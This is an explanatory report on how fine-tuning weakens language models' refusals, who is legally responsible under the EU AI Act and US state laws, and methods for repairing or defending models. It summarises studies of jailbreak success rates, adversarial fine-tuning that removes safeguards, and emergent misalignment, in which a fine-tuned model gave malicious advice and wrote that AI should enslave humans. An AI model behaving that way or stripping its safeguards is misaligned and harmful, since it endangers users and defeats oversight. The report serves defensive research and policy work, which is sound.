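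GSA's June draft created a separate role, with its own duties, for companies that adapt a model through system prompts and guardrails. The final text drops that role and ties subcontractors' duties to whether they handle government data. Nvidia had argued for the data-based rule in its comments: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The approach is practical, since someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and posts it online may never learn that an agency is using it. But it means the contractor alone must find out whether that person weakened the model's refusals.

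### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most duties on the "provider", roughly the organisation that develops a model or AI system and puts it on the European market under its own name. For a licensed model, this is normally the vendor. The Act does not settle who is responsible after someone else fine-tunes the model, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

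The European Commission addressed this in guidelines that it published in July 2025. They concern general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include all the well-known chatbots' models. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, its capabilities or its "systemic risk", meaning the danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most powerful models. To make this workable, the Commission suggested measuring compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The modifier becomes a provider if

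*C*(modification) > *C*(original) / 3,

where *C* stands for training compute.

If a vendor trained a model with 3×10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. A customer that fine-tunes the model with 10²⁰ operations is below the threshold by a factor of 100,000, whether the fine-tuning teaches the model hospital terminology or removes its refusals about biological weapons.

Real fine-tuning projects can fall even further short. Training takes very roughly six operations per weight per token. If the 27,000 examples behind the Aletheia clinic assistant averaged 500 tokens, one pass with a model of 3.09 billion weights would take about 2.5×10¹⁷ operations. Alibaba reported using up to 18 trillion tokens to train the Qwen2.5 family, which would put the original model's training at about 3.3×10²³ operations. The Aletheia team would have needed over 400,000 times as much fine-tuning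 to reach a third of that.

Vendors often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. For the model in the first example, this would lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 3.3×10²⁴, and the customer would still be below it by a factor of more than 30,000.

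If a modifier crosses the threshold, its duties as the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model cover only the modification, including any new training data. The duties are much heavier if the modified model poses systemic risk, because the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what it means.

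### What the original provider has to disclose

The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it for companies that build products on it. This documentation must cover the model's capabilities and limits, including its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture and the kinds of data used to train it. The provider must also publish a summary of the training data, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and keep more detailed technical documentation for the authorities.

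A hospital might still not receive test results comparing the model's refusals before and after it was modified. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them for dangerous behaviour, but it does not give every customer a right to the full results.

The Act also exempts many open-weight models from some of these duties. A provider does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the package for downstream companies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It still needs the copyright policy and the public summary of training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

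Whether a licence qualifies depends on its conditions. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict use by companies above a certain number of users. Llama 4's licence probably fails because it sets such a limit, at 700 million monthly users. Apache 2.0 should qualify, so Gemma 4 and most Qwen models can probably benefit. Developers may keep proportionate restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer that forbade using its model for weapons might have to do the paperwork.

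Because of the exemption, the original provider of an open model may not have had to give any documentation to a medical software firm that fine-tunes it. The firm usually stays below the compute threshold, so it does not become the model's provider either. Developers of the most powerful models who follow the Commission's voluntary code of practice are expected to make their safeguards robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, which partly fills this gap. But earlier research on tamper-resistant training suggests that developers do not yet know how to do this reliably for weights that anyone can download.

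### Changing what a system is for

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These are complete products used for purposes such as hiring or sorting emergency patients, or used as safety-critical parts of regulated products. The rules do not depend on compute. A customer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

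Suppose a European hospital licenses a general chatbot for drafting letters, and a department then writes a system prompt that makes it decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The prompt requires no training compute, but it changes the system's purpose to one on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The hospital could then become the provider, with duties to manage risks, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and have the system's compliance assessed.

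The original provider must then cooperate by supplying information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A hospital that ignores a vendor's ban on clinical use can therefore breach its contract and, if the ban is worded clearly enough, may also lose the vendor's help just as it takes on the vendor's legal role.

A "substantial modification" is a change that was not foreseen or planned for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a hospital's triage system was already high-risk, a small fine-tune that stopped it from sending uncertain cases to a doctor could well qualify. The same fine-tune would be far too small to make the hospital the provider of the underlying general-purpose model.

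Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the dates for high-risk systems have changed. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

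### Is compute a good test?

The Commission chose compute for practical reasons. Developers can estimate it fairly easily, often before training starts, and it combines the amount of data and the size of the model in one number. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. A high threshold exempts the many people who make small changes to models, most of whom could not meet the duties of a major AI company. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure and that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. It expects more to reach that level as modifiers use more compute, and it can revise the guideline.

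Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler were more favourable to compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but recommended them as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

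Both papers are mainly about training new models, and compute is probably less useful for judging modifications. Making a model much more capable takes a lot of compute, but removing its refusals takes very little, as the next section describes. The Commission's test will therefore apply to a company that spends months teaching a model Finnish, but not to someone who removes its safety training in an afternoon.

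Measuring a modification as a fraction of the original model's training compute is a reasonable way to estimate how much of the final model is the modifier's own work, but it is a poor measure of the harm the modifier could cause. A modifier who uses 5×10²³ operations on a model trained with 10²⁴ passes the one-third mark and becomes a provider. A modifier who uses the same amount on a model trained with 3×10²⁵ stays far below the mark, even though the larger model is probably more dangerous without its safeguards.

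A test based on behaviour would address this more directly. For example, a modifier might become responsible if the share of harmful requests the model answers rose by more than a set amount. But someone would have to choose the requests, and a modifier could train the model to refuse those and still answer other harmful ones. A crude test might count the hospital's exception for gentamicin as a safety failure. It would also be excessive to make a small clinic take on all of a provider's duties because its model did badly on one set of questions.

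The better course is to keep compute as the test for a provider's full duties and give everyone who passes on a modified model the small duty of running a standard set of refusal tests before and after the change and publishing both results. Although this would not stop anyone from deliberately removing safeguards, it would help the larger number of people who weaken them by accident, and a hospital could check the results before installing the model.

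### California and New York

The main US state laws on advanced AI focus on the original developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by calling the last part of training a modification. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

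A customer becomes a developer under SB 53 only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations of compute itself. A hospital that fine-tunes a covered model with 10²⁰ operations uses a millionth of that. If OpenAI substantially retrained a covered model to refuse less, it would have to publish a new report, but a customer below that limit could make the same change to a downloaded model without publishing anything.

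Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed also covered some models made by "distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. That version would have applied to some developers who cheaply copy a powerful model's abilities, but not to someone who only fine-tunes away its refusals.

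Crowell & Moring reports that New York's attorney general set up a unit in November 2026 to lead enforcement of the Act. The unit will be able to pursue a large developer that misleads the public about its safeguards, but the Act will usually not cover a customer that removes those safeguards through training.

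## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safety training?

Fine-tuning a model for ordinary work often makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. Some models give almost no more harmful answers than before, others give several times as many, and a few become safer. The weakening matters because procurement rules and AI laws put few duties on customers that fine-tune models for ordinary work.

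### Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

Suppose the hospital group fine-tunes a model on its pharmacists' questions and a set of approved answers. Let *θ* stand for the model's weights and *Δ* for the change that training makes to them. In each example *i*, *xᵢ* is the text the model reads (the system prompt and the question) and *yᵢ* is the approved answer. In a slightly simplified version of the notation used by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuning looks for the *Δ* that minimises

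*L*(task) = −Σ*ᵢ* log *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*; *θ* + *Δ*),

where *p* is the probability that the altered model writes the approved answer. The more likely the approved answers become, the smaller the loss.

This sum contains only the hospital's own examples. Two versions of the model that answer pharmacists equally well get the same score, even if one still refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and the other has stopped refusing. To make the difference count, the hospital would have to add a second term,

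*λL*(safety) = −*λ*Σ*ⱼ* log *p*(*rⱼ* | *hⱼ*; *θ* + *Δ*),

where *hⱼ* is a harmful request, *rⱼ* is a refusal, and *λ* sets how much refusals count compared with pharmacy answers. A dataset without safety examples leaves this term out.

The missing term explains why fine-tuning doesn't protect refusals, and Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why it damages them. Neural networks tend to forget earlier training when they are trained on something new. Helpfulness and harmlessness are also in tension, and a dataset in which the model always answers pushes it towards answering.

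Refusals may be especially fragile because they depend heavily on a small part of the model. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (*NeST*, 2026) searched ten models for neurons (small units of the network) that react much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. The neurons they selected contain about 5.3 million weights on average, less than 0.1% of a typical model in the study. Adjusting only these neurons cut the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1%. Changing a small set of weights is therefore enough to strengthen refusals, though other weights may also contribute to them.

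*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) cites research by Ponkshe and colleagues which found that safety and general ability do not separate cleanly in a model's weights. If so, the hospital can't just lock the safety weights and train the rest. Paramkusham also cites evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If that is right, fine-tuning on thousands of examples that begin with a confident answer could undo much of the safety training.

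Fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals more than it erases them. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7b-chat with a publicly available medical version of it. They averaged the model's internal activity over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones to get a "refusal direction". On harmful prompts, one of the medical version's middle layers pushed about a quarter less strongly in this direction. The drop came almost entirely from earlier layers passing it a weaker signal, rather than from changes to its own weights. Much of what produces a refusal was still in place, which helps explain why some repairs work without retraining.

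### The 2023 finding

Qi and colleagues first showed in 2023 how much fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safety training. They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a downloadable model, themselves. One dataset was Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-4 then graded the models' replies to 330 harmful requests on a scale from one to five.

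A single pass of training on Alpaca, an everyday dataset, raised the share of replies with the worst safety grade from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, another everyday dataset, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Safety declined whether OpenAI or the researchers ran the training. Settings that changed the weights more at each step generally made the decline worse.

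Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data only partly restored the model's safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. The researchers expected this because OpenAI had used people's judgements of many answers to train the original model, while the added examples only gave the model refusals to imitate.

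In Paramkusham's more recent experiments, adding data meant to improve safety raised the attack success rate by 9.6 percentage points on average and by as much as 45 in individual cases. The data consisted of answers that people had preferred in a general conversation dataset. It may have failed because a preferred answer isn't necessarily a refusal. A hospital that adds safety examples should check that they show the behaviour it wants to keep.

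### How much do newer models lose?

Behrouzi and colleagues tested ten publicly available fine-tuned models, and the original models they were built from, on 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get round refusals. On average, the prompts succeeded 44.5% of the time against the originals and 53.8% of the time against the fine-tuned versions.

| Original model | What the further training was for | Before | After |
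|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Russian | 40.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical consultations | 54.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Financial reasoning | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Role play | 58.1% | 74.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning and science, in Chinese | 25.7% | 58.0% |
| Phi-4 | Clinical medicine | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| gemma-2b | Japanese | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| gemma-7b | Korean | 34.0% | 38.6% |
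| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | 50.9% | 61.1% |

Nine of the ten models became less safe after fine-tuning. The median rise was about eight points, and Phi-4-mini alone accounts for about a third of the total rise. The original models were not very safe either, answering an average of 44.5% of these prompts. These rates also depend on which program judges the answers. When Behrouzi and colleagues used a different judge on the original models, the average was 17.0%. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

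*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) found a smaller loss in public derivatives of two small models, scored on fifteen sets of test questions. Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B averaged 50.9 out of 100 for safety, 4.9 points below Meta's safety-trained version. However, one of the eight is the raw model from before that training, and it scored 17.5 points below Meta's safety-trained version. The other seven dropped by about 3.1 points on average, ranging from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2.

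The four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average drop in safety, scoring 64.7 against 64.0 for the original. But they refused harmless requests much more often, and their score for answering those requests fell by 20.1 points. A model that refuses more requests of every kind can look safe on a test that contains only harmful ones.

Han and Takahashi warn against treating their averages as typical of all fine-tuned models, calling the average loss "a study statistic rather than a population degradation rate". They started from about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, filtered them by how well they were documented, and picked a varied shortlist by hand that included some deliberately unsafe versions. The scoring was also noisy, as all three AI judges agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. A version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost just 1.9 points for safety, so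 the score must be a fairly rough guide to refusals.

They also tested larger models, with four derivatives of each. Safety rose by 1.4 points among derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 2.3 among those of Qwen3.5-27B. Four models at each size are too few to tell whether larger models lose less safety. Customers also license hosted models that probably have far more than 27 billion weights, and those may not behave like the ones tested.

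*ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest single comparison because the team knew exactly which model it had started from. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on programming examples, the share of unsafe answers to four sets of harmful questions rose from 3.0% to 27.3%. The paper also reports an 80.2% unsafe rate for a publicly available coding model, but its maker may have built that model from a version of Llama without safety training. If so, much of the gap was there before the fine-tuning.

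### Tests in medicine, law and finance

Customers in healthcare, law and finance often have to fine-tune a model on their own material, and mistakes can have serious consequences. In a controlled test, Paramkusham trained three small models, with between 1 billion and 2.6 billion weights, on questions from these fields. Each model then received 200 undisguised harmful requests.

Among the models that already had safety training, the attack success rate rose by only 3.3 points on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training. That model also became more likely to accept common falsehoods, and its score on a truthfulness test fell by 5.6 to 6.9 points after healthcare or finance training. Llama 3.2 1B gained about two points on the same test after law or finance training. For a hospital, a model that states falsehoods more readily could be a bigger problem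 than one that refuses slightly less often.

Paramkusham had to correct a mistake in his own scoring. His program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", written with a straight apostrophe. Llama 3.2 1B used curly apostrophes, so the program counted many of its refusals as harmful answers. This inflated the model's attack success rate several times over and made its safety appear to have collapsed. A dramatic loss of safety reported in other studies may also depend on how the researchers identified refusals.

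Training on medical text doesn't seem to make models safer. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as giving one patient another patient's medication. They compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose originals and found no significant overall safety benefit. Among open-weight models, size and release date mattered most for safety.

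Tests with general harmful requests can also miss problems in a particular field. Chhabra and colleagues tested publicly available medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2. All three refused all 100 plainly worded general harmful requests, but the medical version answered 28.8% of harmful medical requests, the legal version 17.0% of harmful legal ones, and the financial version 8.5% of harmful financial ones. A financial version of Gemma-2 answered 71.8% of the harmful financial requests. The paper's main results don't include the original models, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of these failures.

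Testing how well the model does its job won't reveal the problem either. *SPQR* (2025) reports that harmless fine-tuning often made image generators less safe while their picture quality stayed the same or improved. The pharmacists might likewise be satisfied with their model's work and not notice that it had become less safe.

### When refusals survive or improve

Some fine-tuned models become safer. The Russian version of Llama-3.2-1B in the table answered jailbreak prompts 8.4 points less often than the original. Han and Takahashi tested what appears to be the same model and found a 6.2-point gain in safety. The two teams used different tests and judges, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise. It is unclear why this model improved.

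Some safety improvements make a model less useful. One derivative of Qwen3-1.7B, adapted to call outside software tools, gained 18.5 points for safety but lost 29.7 for answering harmless requests. After a change like that, a hospital's model could again fail to answer the gentamicin question that led to the fine-tuning. A better general safety score can also hide a loss in a specific area. The Llama-3.1-8B derivatives that scored slightly better for general safety scored 8.4 points worse on requests for help with cyberattacks.

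Nobody can yet predict reliably which models will lose their refusals. Han and Takahashi found that neither a model's stated purpose nor its safety notes were a good guide. The distance each model's refusal direction had moved from the original's was also only weakly related to the overall loss of refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier research in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. Dosing guidelines often use these formats. Small changes to the training set-up can also change the result of a safety test, so the hospital needs to repeat its tests each time it retrains the model, even if the new data is similar.

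### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause harmful behavior outside the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding exchanges in which a user asked for ordinary help and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code. When asked open questions unrelated to code, it also sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans.

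On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The same insecure code did not produce the effect when users in the training examples explained that they needed it for a security class. The effect seems to have depended on the replies in the training examples looking like the work of someone deceiving the user.

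Refusal tests could easily miss the problem in a model like this. Betley and colleagues found that it still refused many harmful requests that a model trained simply to comply would have answered, but it gave troubling answers to innocent questions.

Later research partly explains this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to different kinds of character, including a "toxic persona". Training on bad answers strengthened the toxic pattern, and the model then behaved like that character on other subjects too. This fits the result with the security class, because bad code written as a teaching example doesn't suggest a malicious author.

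In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect without using code. They trained models on bad medical advice, among other data, and found the effect even in a model with half a billion weights. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned. They wrote the bad advice on purpose, and a hospital's records would contain far fewer errors, but the result is a good reason to check the approved answers before training on them.

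It is less certain how easily further training can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports a case where this worked less well. After narrow training on a set of face images, a model that handles pictures and text invented a skydiving scene when asked about an unrelated picture, and an AI judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. Extra training on harmless examples lowered the score to 55, but the new answer was judgemental and relied on stereotypes. This is only one example, but it suggests that a customer should retest a model after trying to correct it.

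### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A customer that finds its model refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning could start again with different data or settings. Several newer methods try to restore the refusals while keeping what the model has learned. They can be used after fine-tuning, unlike tamper-resistant training, which a developer has to do before release.

Behrouzi and colleagues' method, NeST, finds the safety neurons in the original model, then briefly retrains the same neurons in the fine-tuned version, leaving everything else unchanged. The training examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers.

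Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter takes a safety direction from the original model and, without any training, adds a small set of weights that pushes the fine-tuned model in that direction. Extracting the direction takes a minute or two on one processor for a small model. The customer can use the same adapter on every model fine-tuned from the same original and remove it if it causes problems. SPECTRA, the method of Chhabra and colleagues, also uses the original model's refusal direction, but changes only the parts of a layer's output that are most active on harmful prompts.

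Wu and colleagues' EnchTable compares a safe model with a deliberately unsafe copy and treats the difference between their weights as a "safety vector". It adds this vector to the fine-tuned model, using less of it in layers where it would interfere with the new skills. The method doesn't need the customer's training data, but someone has to make the unsafe copy and keep it secure. One vector can serve many models with the same architecture.

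| Method | What it needs besides the fine-tuned weights | What it restored | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeST | The original model; safety examples; a short round of training | Attack success rate on jailbreak prompts fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, averaged over ten models | On the original models, 3.7 points on a general knowledge test and 4.9 on science questions |
| Safety Direction Adapter | The safety-trained original; a few thousand prompts | Safety rose by 8.5 points for Llama-3.2-1B derivatives and 5.6 for Qwen3.5-27B derivatives | Scores for answering harmless requests fell by 2.1 and 7.6 points |
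| SPECTRA | The safety-trained original; harmful and harmless prompts; separate settings for each model | Answers to harmful medical requests fell from 28.8% to 11.6% for medical Llama-2 | At most 1.3 points more refusals of everyday requests |
| EnchTable | The model before fine-tuning; a safe model with the same architecture and an unsafe copy of it | Unsafe answers fell from 27.3% to 5.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on code | 0.6 points on coding tests |

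NeST's result looks the most impressive, but the evidence about its side effects is incomplete. Behrouzi and colleagues measured the loss of ability and the number of unnecessary refusals on the original models after NeST training, not on the ten repaired ones. The models refused only 0.9% of harmless questions, but those questions came from the same collection of reasoning problems that supplied the harmless training examples, and few of them would be likely to trigger a refusal even from a cautious model. Chhabra and colleagues used everyday instructions, which are also easy to recognise as harmless.

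Han and Takahashi used tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals and found larger losses in helpfulness. They also tried an earlier method, SafetyLock, on the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives. It raised safety by 5.8 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 13.8. A pharmacist's question about a toxic dose is much more like these test questions than like a reasoning problem, so the hospital should expect losses closer to those Han and Takahashi found.

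Repairs don't work equally well on every model. SPECTRA barely helped the financial version of Llama-2, where the share of harmful financial requests it answered fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%. On a model based on Mistral, EnchTable cut unsafe answers from 64.8% to 15.0%. Three of the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives did worse overall with the Safety Direction Adapter than without it. Changing the harmless prompts used to calculate the direction fixed this for one of them, the Russian model. The adapter's makers did not test it against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until something works.

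All four methods change the model's weights, so only someone with access to the weights can apply the repair. A hospital that has fine-tuned an open-weight model can do this itself. With a hosted model, or one on a sealed server, the hospital would have to ask the vendor to do it.

If the hospital fine-tuned the model to remove a refusal, a successful repair could bring that refusal back. These repair methods strengthen refusals in general or pull the model back towards the original, which refused to give the gentamicin dose. The hospital therefore needs to test the repaired model on its dosage questions as well as the harmful requests. If it can't get acceptable results on both, it may do better to keep the original model and change the system prompt or the filter instead.

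## How well do safeguards work when the vendor keeps them?

A hospital with a hosted model has to rely on the vendor for repairs to the weights. This dependence has advantages, and the argument for leaving safeguards with the vendor rests on four premises:

1. The vendor knows the model better than any customer does.
2. The vendor sees misuse across many customers and can notice patterns that one customer would miss.
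3. The vendor can repair every copy at once.
4. The vendor can withdraw access from anyone who misuses the model.

The vendor knows the model best. It has the original weights, the examples it used to teach refusals and the results of earlier tests, and the repair methods in the previous section need at least some of these. But the vendor knows less about the customer's work. It can tell whether a fine-tuned model has stopped refusing questions about nerve agents, while a pharmacist can better judge whether the model's answer about gentamicin is right.

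The claim about repairs holds for filters such as Fable 5's, which Anthropic could update for all its hosted customers, although a bad update would also reach all of them at once. The claim is weaker for weights. If a vendor trains a safer version of the model, a hospital's fine-tuned version is still based on the old one, and the hospital doesn't benefit until someone repeats the fine-tuning.

Most of the evidence about detecting misuse and cutting off users comes from vendors' own reports. A vendor that hosts fine-tuning also has several chances to prevent misuse.

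### What the vendor can do around the training

The vendor can screen the customer's data, constrain the training, test the finished model, filter its outputs and watch how people use it. A customer that has downloaded the weights could do all of this too, but nobody can force it to.

Screening training data, as Microsoft does, is the most familiar of these steps, but a determined customer can disguise harmful data well enough to pass a content scan. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that screening also misses data that isn't obviously harmful but still weakens the model, which could include a hospital's pharmacy records.

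Vendors also find it hard to repair a model after fine-tuning has damaged it. When a vendor notices the damage, it may not know which examples were responsible, how they changed the model, or whether the customer will soon fine-tune again on different data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* therefore proposes strengthening the model before any customer's data arrives. The vendor doesn't need to see the data, which should appeal to customers worried about trade secrets, and the fine-tuning service works as before.

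### Removing the part of an update that harms safety

A vendor can also change the training. The simplest way is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data, which adds the safety term that ordinary fine-tuning leaves out. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeGrad* that this works when few of the customer's examples are harmful but fails as their number grows.

Their explanation uses gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the loss falls. At each step the vendor can calculate one gradient for the customer's task, *g*(task), and another for safety, *g*(safe). If the dot product of the two is negative, a step that improves the model at the task makes it less safe.

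When this happens, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the task gradient, a technique known as gradient surgery:

*g*′(task) = *g*(task) − [(*g*(task) · *g*(safe)) / ‖*g*(safe)‖²] *g*(safe).

SafeGrad then updates the model with *g*′(task) + *ρg*(safe), where *ρ* sets the weight given to safety and is normally 1. If the task and safety gradients don't conflict, it leaves the task gradient unchanged.

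Suppose a model has only two weights, with *g*(task) = (1, −5) and *g*(safe) = (1, 1). Their dot product is 1 − 5 = −4, so the two gradients conflict. The squared length of *g*(safe) is 2, so the formula subtracts −4/2 = −2 times (1, 1) from the task gradient. This gives (3, −3), which is at right angles to *g*(safe). Adding *g*(safe) produces a final update of (4, −2).

Adding the two original gradients would have given (2, −4). For a small step of size *η*, each loss falls by about *η* times the dot product of its gradient with the update. The table shows the result.

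| | Update | Change in safety loss | Change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the gradients | (2, −4) | Rises by 2*η* | Falls by 22*η* |
| SafeGrad | (4, −2) | Falls by 2*η* | Falls by 14*η* |

The model learns the customer's task more slowly but no longer becomes less safe in the process.

SafeGrad also trains the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next word when both are given the same harmful prompts. With only ten safety examples, this left 4.6% of answers to harmful requests unsafe, compared with 31.5% when the model learned only to copy refusals.

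Yi and colleagues tested the method mainly on Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Most of these taught it to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the rest were harmful. The defences that needed safety examples got 100. The team then gave the model 1,000 harmful instructions and counted the unsafe answers.

| Harmful share of the training data | No defence | Refusals mixed in | SafeGrad |
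|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

With SafeGrad, an average of 4.0% of answers were unsafe, compared with 49.4% with no defence, and task accuracy fell by only about half a point. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much computing, measured as memory multiplied by time.

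These results are about dishonest customers. When the training data contained nothing harmful, the two gradients hardly conflicted, so SafeGrad had little to remove. The method is therefore less promising for a hospital whose harmless data accidentally weakens the model's refusals.

### A second method and a harder test

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, despite the similar name. It works on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each word draws on the others. Many heads put a surprisingly large share of their attention on a single word or symbol, often the first. Researchers call that word or symbol an attention sink. Surgery measures how strongly each head does this on harmful answers and on refusals, then adds a penalty during training for every head that does it more on harmful answers.

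The team retested SafeGrad alongside their own method. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems, and SafeGrad did much worse than in the original paper.

| | No defence | SafeGrad | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, clean training data | 15.1% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe answers, 10% harmful data | 27.6% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Training time in hours | 0.19 | 1.47 | 0.24 |

The result on clean data fits the suspicion that SafeGrad does little about accidental damage. Surgery looks better for the hospital, and cheaper.

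The comparison isn't entirely fair to SafeGrad because Yi and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, while Liu and colleagues retrained the whole model and used a different program to judge the answers. The gap also depends on the model. On Gemma-2 9B, SafeGrad left 9.5% of answers unsafe and Surgery left 8.2%. Tiansheng Huang worked on both papers, so the comparison was hardly hostile to SafeGrad, but a team usually tunes its own method most carefully.

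Surgery is also sensitive to its settings. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, raising the strength of the penalty from 300 to 500 increased the share of unsafe answers from 11.3% to 22.2%. On Llama, making each training step ten times larger increased the share from 8.9% to 23.3%. It also ruined the model's performance in mathematics, though steps that large did so even without a defence. A vendor that lets customers choose such settings would have to limit them.

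Both methods assume that the vendor runs the training and has a trusted set of harmful prompts paired with refusals. Surgery also needs harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. *Antibody* (2026), another defence for hosted fine-tuning, assumes that the vendor fully controls the process and has a set of refusals. These are reasonable assumptions about a large vendor, since public datasets contain such examples.

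Both teams took the harmful training data and the defence's own examples from the same collection, which is less realistic. The defence therefore used examples of the kind of material it was supposed to resist, but a real attacker's data might look quite different. The vendor's choice of examples also matters to honest customers. If the examples include refusals to answer questions about children's drug doses, the safety term will work against the exception the hospital is trying to teach.

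### Testing the model before anyone uses it

After fine-tuning, the vendor can compare the new model with the original. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, 2025) tested an AI agent that examined both models and the training data, then scored how likely the fine-tuning job was to be malicious. The test included more than 1,400 audits, covering eight known attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models. Basic content screening of the data could not detect the attacks. The agent detected 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

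This is a big improvement on screening, but staff would still have to review the jobs the agent flags, because rejecting them all would turn away many honest customers, such as hospitals. If customers submitted 100,000 jobs and 100 were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of the malicious jobs and also flag about 1,000 honest ones, or roughly 18 for each attacker caught.

Egler also found that the agent struggled with harmless fine-tuning that subtly reduced safety by accident. Running refusal tests before and after training would suit this problem better.

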